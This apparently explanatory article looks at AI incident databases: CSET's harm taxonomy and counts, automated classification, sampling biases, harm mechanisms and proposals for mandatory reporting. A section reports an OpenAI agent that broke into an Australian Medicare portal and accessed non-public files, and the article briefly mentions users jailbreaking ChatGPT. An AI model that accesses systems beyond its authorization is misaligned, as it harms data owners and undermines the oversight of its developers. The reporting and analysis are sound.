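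*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku directly with individual human raters on two narrow topics, injuries from autonomous vehicles and AI chatbots. The model's average kappa with the human raters was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between the humans. There were only a few pairs of raters, and one perfect score may have come from a rater seeing the labels. Still, the result suggests that a language model can be about as consistent as a person when the question is specific.

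MIT's models had more trouble with another part of the test, assigning each incident to a risk level under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications in the test, but the team had developed the clarifications using the same ten incidents. The team plans a larger study and will set aside human-reviewed incidents to check future performance.

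### What automation gains and loses

CSET annotated a few hundred incidents in two years, while the tracker can classify the whole database and reclassify it whenever its makers change a definition. It also rates severity in far more detail than CSET's form records. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a version of the data with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten types, which makes 30 ratings per incident and nearly 45,000 in all.

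The tracker uses CSET's categories of harm but not CSET's full test for AI harm. Mylius describes no separate steps for deciding whether the technology meets a definition of AI, whether its behavior is directly linked to the harm, or whether there is an identifiable victim. The tracker's severity scale also has no level for a near miss. Researchers therefore cannot treat the tracker's ratings as a continuation of CSET's data, even for types of harm with the same name.

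When two people annotate incidents, they may misread different articles, and comparing their answers can expose the mistakes. A language model that misapplies a definition may repeat the error across all 1,600 incidents, and running it again may not reveal the problem because it can give the same wrong answer each time. In MIT's test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

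People can still correct the models' labels, but checking every incident would bring back much of the work the models save. The database now displays machine-made labels for MIT's risk categories beside CSET's annotations. The current label for the Dutch scandal, "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", seems right, and a field shows that nobody has corrected it. An earlier version of the labels also gave the main cause as "other", meaning neither AI nor human. That is understandable for a scandal involving an algorithm, officials and strict rules, but it does little to explain how they combined.

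In its May 2025 policy, the Responsible AI Collaborative prefers taxonomies that are widely applied and kept up to date, which language models make much easier. For new taxonomies in the AI Incident Database, it also wants definitions clear enough to resolve disputes, a reasonable number of categories and documentation of how contributors developed the taxonomy, and it strongly prefers peer review or academic validation. Validation still depends on people reading incidents and recording where they disagree.

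## What the annotated incidents show, and what they cannot show

CSET's first edition covers 100 incidents that had entered the database by July 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database's page for that edition still lists the totals. Annotators found that 41 incidents had caused harm and 15 were near misses, marked the other 44 as unclear, and recorded deaths in eight of the 100.

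The form had categories for harm and near misses, but none for a dangerous fault that had not yet put anyone in immediate danger, called a harm issue in the second edition. Some of the 44 "unclear" incidents were probably harm issues, so the figure does not mean that annotators failed to understand nearly half the reports.

Annotators judged 72 incidents to be accidents and 4 to be "deliberate or expected", and could not tell for the other 24. They counted an incident as an accident if the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly. They counted it as "deliberate or expected" if the system did roughly what at least one of the people responsible for it expected, even if nobody wanted the harm.

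They also rated the severity of the actual or near harm as "negligible" for 46 incidents, "minor" for 19, "moderate" for 12, "severe" for 6 and "unclear" for 16. That leaves at most one incident for the top level, "critical". Under CSET's definitions, any death should make an incident severe or critical. But eight incidents were fatal and at most seven have those ratings, so at least one fatal incident has a lower or "unclear" rating.

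The first edition recorded 18 incidents that caused or nearly caused psychological harm, compared with 17 for harm to physical health or safety. The second edition has no category for psychological harm, so CSET's data cannot show whether it later became more common. Adding the two editions' totals would probably count some incidents twice, such as the Scottish soccer camera incident.

### The second edition's counts

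For the second edition, the AI Incident Database gives separate counts of all annotated incidents and of those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The percentages here are calculated from those counts.

| Label | All annotated incidents | Meeting CSET's definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sector** | | | |
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
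| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| **Basis of differential treatment** | | | |
| Race | 43 | 37 | 86% |
| Sex | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Nation of origin, citizenship or immigrant status | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Religion | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Disability | 11 | 10 | 91% |

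The second column includes only incidents that meet every part of CSET's definition. Harm issues qualify, so in some of the 59 incidents in information and communication, harm may have been plausible rather than definite.

CSET does not explain on the page which answers on its form put an incident in the second column. Presumably an incident qualifies if it passes either the tangible or the intangible assessment, but anyone reproducing the column from the underlying annotations would have to guess how CSET treated incidents with "maybe" answers.

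The incidents that dropped out may still have involved harm. Education lost more than half its incidents, and the page gives no reasons. Some of them may have involved harms outside CSET's categories. For example, the database has an entry about students who used text generators to cheat, which is not a tangible harm and does not clearly fit any of the three intangible ones.

The shares for race and sex are high because CSET recorded differential treatment as an intangible harm. An incident with one of these labels has therefore already met the harm requirement, though it can still fail the other parts of the definition, such as the link to an AI system.

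An incident can also have several labels, because the AI Incident Database's field definitions allow more than one sector and more than one basis of differential treatment. A hiring tool that disadvantaged Black women, for example, could count under both race and sex. Adding 43 and 21 therefore does not give 64 incidents. Across all sectors, the first column has 268 labels and the second has 174. If the page covers the 214 incidents that Paeth and colleagues counted, each has about 1.25 sector labels on average. If it covers the "nearly 300" incidents in CSET's own account, some must have no sector label.

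### Why the counts are not rates of harm

Race is the most common basis of differential treatment in CSET's data, but it may not be the most common in the database or in the world. Hoffmann wrote in 2025 that CSET had not selected the incidents at random and that they were not representative of the database at the time. A category can have a high count just because the sample overrepresents it.

The annotations also cannot provide an accident rate for the 28 transportation incidents, because they do not include how far the vehicles drove. The number of accidents may be higher than 28, since one entry can cover several. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, describe an entry from mid-2023 about a US investigation into crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot. By then there were more than 736 reported crashes.

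The database depends heavily on English-language news. According to Hoffmann and Frase, more than 99 percent of its reports were in English on March 20, 2023. They think it probably undercounts incidents worldwide and favors those in English-speaking countries. Even the Dutch benefits scandal is documented there partly by English-language articles in Vice and Politico. A similar scandal that only local newspapers covered would have been much less likely to be included.

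Journalists also prefer some stories to others. Hoffmann expects the database to contain too many attention-grabbing incidents and too many that fit a current public debate, such as misuse of generative AI. Harmful but less newsworthy uses of AI are probably underrepresented. The same bias may affect the counts for individual companies. Google developed the AI system in 18 of the first edition's 100 incidents, three times as many as Amazon, the next highest. Google's products have a huge number of users, and reporters watch the company closely, so the figure is weak evidence about how safe its systems are.

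Even well-reported incidents usually lack technical details, because developers rarely publish much about how they built a system. Hoffmann and Frase also expect the database to underrepresent problems that arise before a system is in use, since outsiders seldom hear about them.

Some harms are hard to record as incidents because they have no clear date, place or victim. Hoffmann's examples are the consequences of AI's energy use, the damage to education from overreliance on AI, and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. MIT's tracker does not capture such harms either. The database's editors do accept some entries about harms to society as a whole. Paeth and colleagues cite one on YouTube, whose recommendation system reportedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's legitimacy. They consider such entries perhaps the hardest to analyze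 and compare with others.

### A random sample of 200 incidents

Hoffmann's 2025 study dealt with one of these problems, the selection of incidents. Hoffmann first studied the 200-odd incidents CSET had already annotated and looked for recurring ways in which AI had led to harm. This produced six "mechanisms", three intentional and three unintentional:

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
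|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends | 4chan users faked celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' software |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker manipulates the system | Users tricked ChatGPT into giving instructions for crimes |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries |
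| Failure of human oversight | People supervising the system do not correct it | Staff accepted many results from software that flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious |
| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects where it is used | Starbucks's scheduling software gave workers unpredictable hours |

Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by mechanism, drawing from the whole database, which had grown by more than half since 2023. AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the totals again add up to more than 200.

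Because this sample was random, it supports an estimate for the whole database. The 89 incidents are 44.5 percent of the sample, and the usual margin of error for a sample of this size is about seven percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance in which incidents were selected, not for mistakes in classification, and Hoffmann does not mention a second annotator. Random selection also does not remove the biases in how incidents entered the database, so the estimate does not apply to AI harm in general.

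In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse. When somebody publishes a deepfake, for example, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it came from a general image generator or an app built to make deepfakes. The difference matters because governments can ban apps designed for abuse, but banning every image generator that somebody might misuse would also stop legitimate uses. For nearly a quarter of the sample, public reports do not contain enough information to choose between these approaches.

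These 48 incidents also suggest that intentional harm makes up a larger share of incidents than it did in the first edition. Both possible explanations involve somebody who meant to do harm, so at least 24 percent of the incidents in the random sample were intentional. In 2021, annotators judged only 4 percent of incidents to be deliberate or expected. The increase is probably partly real, since generative AI has made deepfakes and scams much easier to produce. But its size is uncertain because the two studies defined intent differently, the first left 24 incidents unclear, and news coverage of misuse has grown.

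Hoffmann concludes more broadly that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Many of the examples involve simple systems built for one purpose, which is good evidence against regulating only the most powerful models. The examples are weaker evidence about the correlation, because Hoffmann did not measure the capabilities of the systems involved and nobody knows how many simple and advanced systems were in use without causing an incident. Some more recent incidents depend directly on what advanced models can do.

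### Three months before the public knew

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) on September 24. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline drawn largely from the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account:

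- In mid-August, OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity.
- On September 10, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned.
- Staff read the email the next day, and the agency notified Australia's cybersecurity authorities on September 15.
- On September 22, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details.

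Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government. The AI Incident Database's editors had no report to work from until somebody made the breach public. An August count of incidents would have missed it, however carefully annotators applied CSET's definitions.

A duty to report would have shortened only part of the delay, because for about two months OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for several weeks without telling the government. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

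Existing laws, the main ones of which are summarized by Sidhu and colleagues, might not have required a report. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for "serious" incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to property or violations of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition covers death or injury after a loss of control or unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in certain ways. New York has adopted the same definition. The Australian agent read non-public statistics files without injuring anyone, which does not seem to qualify unless it also deceived OpenAI in one of those ways.

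### Frase's proposals for better reporting

Frase and Ren Bin Lee Dixon had been working on the reporting problem since 2023. In *AI Incident Collection*, they describe the worldwide adoption of AI as an experiment already under way. Because tests before release do not always reveal how a system will behave in use, they recommend treating its deployment as an observational study, with a plan for what to record and when.

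They divide reporting into three types. Mandatory reporting gives the most consistent data and can reveal root causes, but it burdens small organizations, takes time to establish and needs enforcement. Voluntary reporting is less of a burden, but organizations may leave out whatever embarrasses them. Citizen reporting, by journalists, academics and members of the public, is good at catching unexpected harms, but it is the messiest type and rises and falls with public interest. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on citizen reporting.

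Frase and Dixon also warn against relying too much on fixed fields, with an example from banking. US banks had to file a highly structured report on any transaction over $10,000, and criminals learned to move money without triggering it. A later form let banks describe suspicious activity in their own words. The new reports were harder to analyze but much better at revealing new crimes. Similarly, the standard answers in CSET's taxonomy are easy to count, but a new kind of harm may show up only in the notes.

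For severe incidents such as deaths, Frase and Dixon suggest a quick first report with basic facts, followed by a fuller analysis. If a similar rule had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to notify the government before it finished investigating. Frase and Dixon would also require reports of all AI incidents in law enforcement, however minor, but would not require a report when a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on the stairs.

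In 2024 Dixon and Frase proposed combining all three types of incident reporting in one US framework with a standard classification. They noted that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, while transportation had boards that investigated the causes of accidents and recommended safety measures. They wanted a similar board for AI and suggested exploring automated data collection to capture technical details. Automation has limits, though. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

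*AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* followed in January 2025. According to CSET's summary, the proposed reporting form would record details of the harm and the system, who was affected, and the circumstances of the incident. An independent agency would look for facts not apparent when the first report comes in. Sidhu and colleagues note that the proposal treats near misses as incidents, whereas the EU's definition of a serious incident does not include them.

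Mandatory incident reporting would address some of the main weaknesses in CSET's data. Developers would have to supply technical details that journalists cannot get, and an investigator could find out whether a deepfake came from a general model or a purpose-built app. The reports would still not provide a rate of harm unless somebody also measured how much people used the systems. They would also miss diffuse harms, because no single event would trigger a report.

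Paeth and colleagues, including Frase, cautioned in 2024 that some facts would stay unknown even under mandatory reporting. A developer may not have kept adequate logs, or somebody may have destroyed them. A customer may have changed the system or connected it to other systems in ways the developer cannot see. Even complete records may not settle whether a harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues do not think this should deter reporting, since aviation and cybersecurity have kept up reporting systems despite similar uncertainty.
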